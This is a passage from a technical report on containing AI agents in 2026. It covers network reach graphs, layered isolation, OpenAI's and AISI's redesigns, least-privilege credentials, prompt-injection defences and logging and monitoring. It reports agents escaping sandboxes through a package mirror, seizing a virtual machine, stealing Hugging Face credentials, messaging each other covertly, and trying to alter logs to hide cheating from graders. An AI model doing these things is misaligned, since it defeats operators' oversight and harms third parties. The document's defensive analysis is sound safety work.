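The remaining arrangements replace outside resources with copies. A package mirror is an internal store of software, like OpenAI's package service, and a web cache is a store of saved web pages. The difficulty with both is handling requests for items they don't hold. If a mirror or cache fetches a missing item live, it is still connected to the internet, and the agent's request determines where it connects.

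OpenAI's old environment had both package mirrors and a web cache. The company set up the mirrors to reduce direct contact with public software registries and make installation more reliable, and it offered the cache to workloads that needed web content. According to OpenAI, on 26 May agents in one workload reached the internet through the cache and set up a repository on Hugging Face. An agent can't create a repository on a saved copy of a website, so the cache must have been passing requests to live sites.

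### Reach as a graph

A list of permitted destinations understates what an agent can contact, because each destination has connections of its own. A graph makes these visible. Draw every service as a node, and draw an arrow from A to B if A can make B act, for instance by making it send a request. The agent's reach is every node that lies on some path of arrows starting from its sandbox:

reach(sandbox) = { v : there is a path sandbox → … → v }

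To find everything an agent could reach, the operator lists the destinations the sandbox can contact directly, adds everything those destinations can contact, and repeats the step until nothing new appears. The list may overstate the agent's reach, because a mirror that can contact ten sites may not forward the agent's requests to any of them. Assuming the worst is still sensible, because an agent that takes over the mirror "borrows its connectivity", in the words of GitLab's analysis of agent sandboxes, and can then contact all ten.

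In OpenAI's environment, the sandbox can't connect directly to the internet, so a test that tries to open a public website from inside it will fail, as it should. But the sandbox can connect to the mirror, and the mirror can connect to the internet. A better firewall around the sandbox would not close this indirect path, because it has to let requests to the mirror through.

The operator has to stop the package mirror from making any outbound connections. One way is to add a loader, a separate computer that downloads approved packages and copies them into the mirror.

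| Design | Arrows | Agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | sandbox → internet | internet |
| Mirror that fetches on request | sandbox → mirror, mirror → internet | mirror, internet |
| Mirror filled by a loader | sandbox → mirror, loader → mirror, loader → internet | mirror |

In the last design, the loader can reach the mirror, but the mirror can't make the loader do anything, so the path stops there. This design delays agents when they need a package that nobody approved in advance, because it is unavailable until someone adds it.

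The graph should also include the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, with an arrow only from harness to sandbox. AISI acknowledges that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. A successful attack would add an arrow from the sandbox to Inspect, which can contact the internet and the model's provider. The graph for GitLab's sandbox always has arrows to four destinations, including the customer's own GitLab server, because the sandbox allows them whatever the customer puts on the allowlist.

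Information can pass between agents even when requests cannot. Suppose sandboxes A and B can both read from and write to the mirror. Neither can make the other act, so the graph contains no path between them. Yet A can leave a file that B later reads, which is how OpenAI's agents got a message board. To find such channels, the operator needs a second graph that shows where information can move. It has an arrow from A to the mirror if A can write there, and an arrow from the mirror to B if B can read it. Making the mirror read-only for agents removes the arrow from A. The messages that OpenAI's red-team agents passed through shared processor hardware are harder to prevent, because a diagram of network services would not include the processor.

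Both graphs show the connections the operator believes exist, and the real ones may differ. AISI built Zero Energy, the simulated company network in the test that Help Net Security describes, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The mistake was inside the simulated network, so it damaged only the measurement, but it is evidence that expert review can miss an unintended connection.

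### Why layers must be independent

Operators use several layers of isolation because any one of them may fail. A second layer helps less if the same event can defeat both. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each have a 1% chance of failing during a test, and that the failures are independent. Both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

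Now add a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats both at once, such as a stolen administrator password that works on both. If the shared flaw is absent, the layers fail as before. The total is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%.

The shared flaw makes a joint failure about 51 times as likely, even though the flaw is less likely than the failure of either layer. Reducing the chance of this flaw therefore helps more than making each layer more reliable. Making each layer ten times as reliable lowers the chance of a joint failure only from 0.51% to about 0.50%, whereas halving the chance of the shared flaw cuts it almost in half.

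Even independent layers give limited protection to an operator that runs many tests. If all the layers fail together in 0.01% of tests, the chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 independent tests is about 63%. The risk is higher when agents leave each other notes, because all of them can then use a way out that one of them finds.

Safeguards in the 2026 incidents shared several flaws. In the tests that Irregular built, the written instructions and the network settings were not independent safeguards, because both relied on the mistaken belief that the environment was offline. At OpenAI on 9 July, the network controls provided a second layer of protection by blocking an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but they had to allow the package service, and the agent got out through it. Adding a second firewall does not block traffic through a service that both firewalls allow.

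### The redesigns of autumn 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a new design that assumes any single agent, service or computer may be compromised, including through a flaw that nobody yet knows about. High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the cluster, the group of linked computers that runs the sandboxes. Technical controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

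OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still use. Of its changes, this one responds most directly to the July breach, in which the package service was the way out. The new rules bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service, and allow them at most a cache. Other research work could still fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval.

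OpenAI was still introducing these changes when, on 20 September, one of its advanced models exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The company halted training until 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world", a large indexed store of saved web pages. Agents still get browsers and tools for running code, but may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

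OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists the resulting layers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines around them, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. In the graph, OpenAI has tried to delete every arrow into the internet node. A complete block is easier to check than a long allowlist because any outside connection is a fault, and nobody has to judge whether it was permitted.

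OpenAI tested the design by having teams of its strongest models try to break it. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The company says it fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and expanded its monitoring to check for attempts to collaborate. Some of these channels may remain, because monitoring detects a channel without closing it.

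These findings weaken TechRadar's argument that escapes mostly result from poor configuration, because OpenAI had hardened these virtual machines and its models still escaped. The tests are also the best reason to trust the new design more than the old one, though the evidence comes from the company that built it. Red-teaming can't establish that no flaws remain, and a future model may find flaws that today's models missed. OpenAI now runs the tests continuously and says it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

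AISI had to decide when an agent should have an internet connection, not repair a broken barrier. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute concluded teams should have to justify internet access rather than receive it by default. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

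AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI has made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It describes them as a first phase, after which AISI could resume most, but not all, evaluation activity. The new default is a bigger drawback for AISI than it would be for most operators, because AISI's hacking tests were meant to give agents the tools a real attacker would have.

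### What isolation costs research

A test that withholds those tools may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker. One remedy is to install the tools in the sandbox beforehand. In the Zero Energy test, the models started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. The models also built or repaired their own tools, so missing software may distort the results less for the most capable models than for weaker ones.

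Virtual machines can also make a test less realistic by interfering with security features. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections in Zero Energy, including one that guards stored login credentials, because they depend on virtualisation and worked badly in a virtual machine running inside another. The models' goal was to recover a form of an administrator's password, so the missing protection may have made some routes easier. A less realistic test can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. Zero Energy also had none of the cloud login services that most organisations now use, and a test environment cut off from the internet can only simulate them.

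Saved web pages are similarly limited, because an agent can read them but can't use them to learn how a live site responds to a purchase or a login. That matters to a company that wants to sell web-browsing agents, and OpenAI supplements its saved pages with simulated websites. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it.

An offline environment could also recreate one of the conditions behind the July breach, because a page missing from the store can make an ordinary task impossible. An operator that disconnects its agents therefore has to check that each task can be solved with what's in the sandbox, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

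Disconnecting models is also hard because so many people work on their training environments. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten replies telling the company to unplug its models. He answered that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Having so many researchers involved is also a reason to enforce disconnection centrally, since some of them will make mistakes if they can all change the settings.

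Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a stronger objection. He told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to wherever the centres are, such as Iowa, and he doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. His first point applies to complete physical disconnection. Researchers can send work into a cluster over a controlled link without giving the agents there any way to send requests out, although the link also has to be defended.

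His second point is now partly out of date. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting alone. OpenAI has said it will keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that it has not said what those improvements would be.

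## Designing the tools, credentials and APIs an agent may use

A sandbox can limit an agent to one service and still let it do damage there. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a consumer's AI agent, built on Claude, had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation while trying to book a class. The gym's API (the interface through which programs send requests to a service) let any caller cancel anyone's booking. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, points out that no isolation boundary would have stopped this, because the agent used access it had legitimately. Authorization controls what an agent may do within the services that isolation lets it reach.

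Suppose a laboratory agent's sandbox blocks everything except the database that holds its data, but the agent logs in with a password that gives it full access to the whole department's records. The agent can delete every other group's results even if the sandbox works perfectly. *AgentWall* (2026) explains that containers and virtual machines restrict the environment but don't check whether an action suits the user's task.

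A related failure is the "confused deputy", a go-between that uses its own authority to do something the person asking has no right to do. A student might ask a department's agent for a file that only the professor may open, and the agent hands it over because it has access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends checking authorization at every tool call, instead of trusting an agent for a whole session because it logged in at the start. The check has to cover the action, its target and the person whose authority the agent is using.

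### One request, step by step

Suppose a university agent is analysing protein data for Project A and needs the campus cluster to run a job on four processors for two hours. A careful design would handle the request like this:

1. When the run starts, the operator gives the agent an identity of its own and records who started it. Two agents working for the same scientist get different identities.
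2. An identity service issues a credential that permits job submissions for Project A and nothing else. It expires when the task ends, or after an hour if that comes first.
3. A broker, which is a program outside the sandbox, holds the credential. The agent sends its request without any secret, and the broker adds the credential on the way to the cluster.
4. The agent makes the request through a narrow tool with typed inputs, meaning fields that accept only one kind of value. This tool accepts one to eight processors, a running time of up to four hours, and a script from the project's folder.
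5. The cluster checks for itself that this agent, acting for this scientist, may submit this job for Project A.
6. The cluster deducts eight processor-hours from the run's quota of 200.
7. The broker and the cluster each log the agent, the scientist, the inputs and the decision, in a place the agent can't edit.

Short lifetimes matter because a stolen credential is useful only until it expires. CoSAI attributes part of the damage at Hugging Face to a fixed database password and a reusable key to the company's private network. A broker makes theft harder but doesn't prevent misuse, because the agent can still ask the broker for anything the credential permits. The credential therefore needs narrow permissions even if the agent never sees it.

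A tool with a narrow purpose can still let an agent do other things. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of the standard command for finding files, which can also run code on the files it finds. They would replace it with a tool that only searches. The job tool in step 4 has a similar weakness because one of its fields accepts a script. The script runs on the cluster, outside the agent's sandbox, so the cluster has to confine the job separately.

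Step 6 sets a quota because a limit on each request doesn't limit the total. The tool's largest job uses 32 processor-hours, so an agent that submitted a hundred of them would use 3,200. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Processor time is easy to add up, but it is much harder to tell when a series of individually harmless database queries has revealed too much.

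*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Developers would build the checks that run before a tool does, deployers would decide when an agent must ask for fresh authorization, and cloud platforms would supply the isolated environments.

### Passing work to another agent

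Agents often hand part of a task to a helper agent. If the helper receives a copy of the first agent's credential, it can do everything the first agent can, however small its own job is. Its authority should instead be the overlap between what the first agent may do and what the subtask needs:

authority(helper) = authority(first agent) ∩ needs(subtask)

A helper that draws a chart for Project A would get read access to one results file and no permission to submit jobs. These limits hold even if the helper, like Faraday's programming agent, never sees the original instructions.

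The operator has to divide an agent's quota among its helpers rather than give each one the full amount. If an agent with 200 processor-hours gives each of five helpers a 200-hour allowance, no helper has more than the agent had, but together they can use 1,000 hours.

CoSAI recommends that a request fail if the receiving service cannot express the narrower permission. That would rule out many services that offer only a single key with full access, unless the operator puts a broker in front of them to enforce the narrower permission.

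Sharing a credential among many runs removes the separation between them, as it did in OpenAI's package service, and makes the log much less useful. If 500 runs use one credential, a log entry that records the credential could have come from any of them, and the operator can't cut off one run without cutting off the rest.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses risks that arise from several agents together. For example, one agent may read unpublished data and write to a shared folder, while another may read the folder and post to a public website. Together they can leak the data without either exceeding its permissions. An agent with no access to sensitive data can also be dangerous if it can approve someone else's access. A reviewer therefore needs the graph of information flows from the previous section, with each agent's permissions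 marked on it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to software and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

The protocol's November 2025 specification bases authorization for remote servers on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The agent's software must request a token (a temporary credential) for a specific server. That server must reject tokens not meant for it and must not pass the token it receives to another service. These rules make it harder to turn a server into a confused deputy.

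However, authorization is optional in that specification, and a server on the user's own machine usually takes its credentials from its environment. Each service also decides how narrow its permissions are, so the gym could have followed every rule and still let each member cancel everyone else's bookings. Surapani and colleagues cite separate research that found MCP servers often run with broad access to the host computer. An operator's statement that it "uses MCP authorization" is therefore weak evidence of least privilege.

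### Which actions need a person's approval

A reasonable starting point is to ask whether someone could undo each action the agent might take. Agents can take reversible actions automatically, and a person should approve most of those that are hard or impossible to reverse. The system should refuse some actions even if a person approves them during a run, because no legitimate task requires them.

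The university agent reads data, submits computing jobs and proposes an order to a DNA synthesis company, which manufactures DNA from a sequence that the customer supplies. Its permissions might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Project A's data | nothing to undo, but a leak is permanent | automatic | read-only, no outside connection |
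| Write to the run's own folder | yes, from saved versions | automatic | storage cap |
| Submit a job within the quota | partly: someone can cancel it, but the time is gone | automatic | 32 processor-hours a job, 200 a run |
| Submit a job beyond the quota | partly | human approval | approver sees the cost and the reason |
| Draft a DNA order | yes | automatic | tool saves a draft and can't contact the supplier |
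| Place the DNA order | no, once the supplier ships it | human approval | a named scientist orders from their own account |
| Overwrite the original data | only from a backup | refusal | storage service enforces it |
| Change its own permissions or quota | perhaps too late | refusal | no tool or credential for it |

Reading changes nothing, but it is safe only as long as the agent has nowhere to send what it reads. If the operator later gives the agent a web connection, the first row of the table needs a new decision.

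For the DNA order, the agent should not hold a purchasing credential. If it held one and an approval window were the only safeguard, a fault in that window would let the agent place an order without approval. The scientist's approval should apply to one exact sequence, supplier and quantity, and lapse if the agent changes any of them. It doesn't replace biosecurity screening of the sequence.

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*) built PegasusAI Studio, a working system that uses similar rules, for scientists who run large computations on shared research computers. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can work in the user's project folders without asking but needs confirmation for riskier actions. At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but Thareja and colleagues have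 not assigned any class of action to this level.

At the default level, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to a settings file there could alter the agent's permissions. It also has to ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. This submission rule is stricter than the one in the table above, where the university agent can submit small jobs by itself.

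In one case, the agent was reconstructing the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. Two runs failed because some required container images were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs finished less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed two messages. The approval rules evidently didn't make the system unworkable, but the evidence shows little beyond that, because Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, most users so far have been developers or collaborators, and nobody has compared Studio with another way of working.

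Studio departs from step 1 of the secure request by running the agent as the user, with the user's own token for the job scheduler. This avoids a shared account and means that the agent never has more rights than the user. If the user works on several projects, though, the agent may have far more rights than its task needs. The scheduler also records the agent's jobs as the user's, so an investigator needs other records to tell which of them submitted a job, and Studio keeps the text of conversations and tool calls only if the user has agreed.

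A common objection to approval rules is that people stop reading the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and they cite research on app privacy notices, which people ignore once they find them annoying. If a run makes 300 tool calls and each takes ten seconds to check, the reviewer spends 50 minutes checking them, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

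This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a weaker one against asking about a DNA order that comes up once a month. Studio reduces the number of requests by not asking about ordinary edits, but a scientist who resubmits a failing workflow a dozen times in an afternoon may well stop reading the requests by the end. An operator can check for this by recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful reviewer would reject.

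### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding hostile instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a dataset description. Research agents are exposed because they spend much of their time reading text written by strangers.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, in which an outsider's text uses the user's authority. Good credentials don't prevent it because the hijacked agent makes the request itself, so its identity is genuine and the broker supplies the right credential. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but the attacker can still do anything the agent is permitted to do.

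Developers can train models to resist instructions injected through untrusted text, or filter for them, but neither method guarantees protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some injections will work. They therefore require that untrusted text be unable to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. In the strictest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a looser one, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted, so hostile text can change the content of an email but can't make the agent send a second one.

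Another of the six designs suits literature reviews. Suppose the university agent has to collect a protein's melting temperature from 500 papers. A separate model without tools reads each paper and may return only a number. Malicious instructions hidden in one paper can then falsify that paper's entry, but they can't reach the main agent or affect the other 499 entries.

Safer designs can make an agent less useful. For an agent that writes software, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reduces outside code to a rigid description of its functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The agent never sees the explanations and examples that a human programmer would rely on. They reason through such trade-offs in ten case studies but do not measure them.

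Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025 as a more flexible design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values such as names or dates from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the operator's policy.

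CaMeL can block some leaks that a sandbox can't. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a hijacked agent that sends confidential data in a plausible email. A sandbox that permits email would let the message through, but CaMeL can block it because the data's tag doesn't list the recipient as a permitted reader.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted injections, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks instead of relying on a fixed set, and these also rarely succeeded against the system-level defences it tested, including CaMeL.

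CaMeL's overhead depends on what one measures. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with an OpenAI model from 2024, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that tasks took 165 seconds on average with one model and 105 with another. It describes this as 10 to 100 times slower than no defence, though its other figures suggest a factor of about ten. Both papers propose rival defences, so their authors had a reason to make CaMeL look inefficient.

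The CaMeL defence may add more overhead for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded about 13,000 output tokens without a defence and 456,000 with CaMeL. The defended agents had five attempts at each task, which probably inflates the difference, but the planner also had to write long programs that covered every state the screen might be in.

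CaMeL suits submitting jobs and orders better than exploratory research. Its privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that this requires a description in advance of what each tool returns. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-off job. Exploratory experiments are harder to accommodate because the next step depends on a result that nobody has seen yet.

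The guarantee also has limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) mathematically analyses two-model designs. An injection can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can make an answer wrong, which the plan will then use. This may be the more likely harm for a scientific agent, since a false melting temperature can ruin a paper without any unauthorised action. The paper also finds that tagging data doesn't always keep it secret. If the plan emails one person when the notes mention a failed trial and another person when they don't, anyone who sees which email went out learns something about the notes, even though neither email quotes them.

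### What three agent frameworks provide

Most operators build their harness from a framework, a package of ready-made parts for building agents. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three frameworks against six containment principles, using documentation, source code and published security studies. Two raters scored each framework on each principle by whether the safeguard was on by default, available if the developer configured it, or absent. A third rater helped settle disagreements.

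| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check between the model's plan and its execution | configurable | absent | configurable |
| Limits on each session's tools, inputs, rate and duration | configurable | absent | configurable |
| Checks on what enters long-term memory | absent | absent | absent |
| Security checks at every stage the data passes through | configurable | absent | configurable |
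| Verified identity on messages between agents | absent | absent | configurable |
| Live detection of abnormal behaviour | configurable | configurable | configurable |

None of the 18 safeguards was on by default. The raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but some scores are debatable. The OpenAI framework fails on memory because it has no built-in memory to protect, yet it gets credit for verified messages without having cryptographic verification. AutoGPT gets credit for automatic detection because a human can watch it. "Configurable" often means that only part of the safeguard exists.

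Hossain and colleagues tested LangChain with a simulated agent that decides on welfare benefits. Without a policy check, all 100 hostile tool requests succeeded, including attempts to read files outside the permitted folder. A simple check that refused unlisted tools and locations blocked all 100 and took about 0.13 milliseconds per call. In another test, a single false policy note in the agent's memory caused it to reject every later eligible applicant from one region. This also happened with larger commercial models, so using a better model did not make up for the missing check.

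These tests are good evidence that the basic safeguards require few resources, but not that they would survive a determined attacker, because Hossain and colleagues wrote the defences with these attacks in mind and concede that rewording could defeat their memory check. The researchers did not run the other two frameworks, and the documentation they consulted dates from 2025.

At least one of the gaps appears to have lasted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) reports that the OpenAI framework checks inputs and outputs and records each handoff between agents, but still leaves the deployer to narrow the second agent's authority and enforce limits on individual actions. A university that builds on this framework therefore has to add those controls itself before it gives an agent access to the cluster or the DNA supplier.

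## Recording, monitoring and stopping an agent

Permissions don't help if somebody sets them up wrongly. The operator then has to find out what the agent did, preferably while it is still running. Suppose the university agent works overnight, and in the morning 40 of Project A's original data files are missing. In its last message, the agent reported that it had cleared some temporary files. The university can reconstruct the run only from the records it arranged to keep beforehand.

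### What a run should leave behind

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | which model acted, and whether anyone can run it again | the server that runs the model |
| Harness version, tools and sandbox image | how software turned the model's output into actions | the system that starts the run |
| Full prompt and any later messages | what anybody told the agent to do | harness |
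| Permissions and credentials | what the agent could do, and on whose authority | identity service |
| Tool calls and results, with times | what the agent asked for and what came back | harness and the service it called |
| Network traffic | what the agent's code contacted | gateway |
| File changes | what the agent created, altered or deleted | storage service |
| Approvals and refusals | who allowed an action, and what they saw first | approval system |
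| Alerts and responses | when somebody knew, and what they did about it | monitoring system |

In the example, the tool calls would show the deletion command, the storage record would show which files it removed, and the permissions would show why the storage service allowed the deletion. The prompt might show that a student had asked the agent to free up disk space. Without the prompt, the agent would appear to have deleted the files on its own initiative.

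These records are much less useful if nobody can match them up. Each entry needs the run's identifier and a time from a synchronised clock, and a helper agent's entries also need the identifier of the run that started it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted actions to be traceable across agents. They also stressed keeping detailed records of the models, data sources, identities and outside suppliers involved.

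### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that is short of disk space may delete a log inside its sandbox as it would any other file there, without meaning to hide anything. Some agents do mean to hide something. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face breach sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader would not notice cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is good evidence for keeping those logs separately, although a successful alteration would also have been harder to observe.

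Records should therefore leave the sandbox as soon as the system produces them. The run should be able to add entries to the log store but not change or delete existing ones. The harness should log each tool call before carrying it out, so that the request is still on record if a crash loses the result. Credentials for the log store and the monitoring tools also have to stay out of the agent's reach. At OpenAI in July, such credentials were within an agent's reach.

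Operators can make later changes detectable by chaining the entries together. Each entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A person who controls the whole store could recompute all the fingerprints, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to somebody else. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

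A service's own log is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's account, because the service writes its entry when it acts on a request. The agent writes its account afterwards, from whatever the harness showed it. If a deletion succeeds but the confirmation times out, the agent may honestly report that it deleted nothing. It may also summarise a long run badly, or have learned in training that confident reports score well.

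The Hugging Face investigation depended on records from outside the agents' environment. After OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, it asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents stored their files. From these matches, the companies could tell without questioning any agent that they were probably investigating the same incident.

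Service logs have gaps too. The storage log can show that the agent's identity deleted 40 files, but not why, so an investigator also needs the transcript. If the two disagree about what happened, the investigator should normally trust the service's log.

### What each layer of monitoring misses

An operator can monitor an agent through its transcript, the host computer, the network and the identities it uses. The accounts of the 2026 incidents include alerts from three of these four layers.

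| Layer | What a monitor watches | Alert in 2026 | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | messages, visible reasoning, tool calls | OpenAI's September escape | effects that the tool results don't report |
| Host | running programs, file changes, attempts to gain more rights | — | damage on somebody else's computer |
| Network | destinations, volume and pattern of traffic | OpenAI on 27 June, AISI on 28 July | misuse of a permitted service |
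| Identity | log-ins, use of credentials, changed permissions | OpenAI on 19 July | misuse within the credential's permissions |

Most of these monitors would have missed the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. The network monitor would have shown an ordinary request to a permitted site, the identity monitor a valid member, and the host monitor nothing unusual. Only the transcript could have shown that the agent was cancelling someone else's booking. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop similarly concluded that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

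A transcript can miss what a script does while it runs. If an agent runs an analysis script that contacts 200 addresses but prints only "finished", the transcript will include that output, but only the network log will show the connections. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can also miss what several agents do together, such as leaving notes for each other in a package service.

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a problem even when it has the complete transcript. OpenAI found this with a model it had trained to work for long periods. Each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that evaluates the run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

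OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. One of them was a command that would have stopped every program the agent had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. That rating seems too low, since only luck prevented damage. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so they can't give a reliable detection rate.

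### OpenAI's live monitoring

OpenAI monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous before the Hugging Face breach, and afterward extended live monitoring to far more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that starts with checks that use few resources and sends anything suspicious to checks that use more.

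The first stage uses activation classifiers, small detectors that take little compute and read the model's internal activity for every token it produces. If a classifier finds a possible problem, AI investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the order of events for signs of problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. A university that rents a model usually can't copy the first stage, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

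OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The safety, security and research teams are paged at any hour about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, responders would have had to pause the run that triggered the June alert.

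In August the rule covered all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, it covered every use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run it. If agents use 1,000 processor-hours, monitoring them takes about 200 more, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

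OpenAI's main evidence that its monitoring system works is a replay of the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. According to its timeline, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. The 30-hour figure therefore seems to start from a later escape, the takeover of a virtual machine on 9 July. The system may have missed the earlier access or treated it as less serious. An alert on either date would still have left enough time to stop the runs.

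The system had a live test on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The live test is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had not chosen the case in advance.

Much of this monitoring relies on models reasoning openly. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's visible reasoning doesn't always reflect its goals (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had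 expected, so visible reasoning may be becoming less reliable in the newest models.

AISI has also monitored its evaluations live since about the start of October 2026. This should make delays like the three-day one in July much shorter, as long as someone is on duty to respond.

### How many alerts people can check

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

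True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

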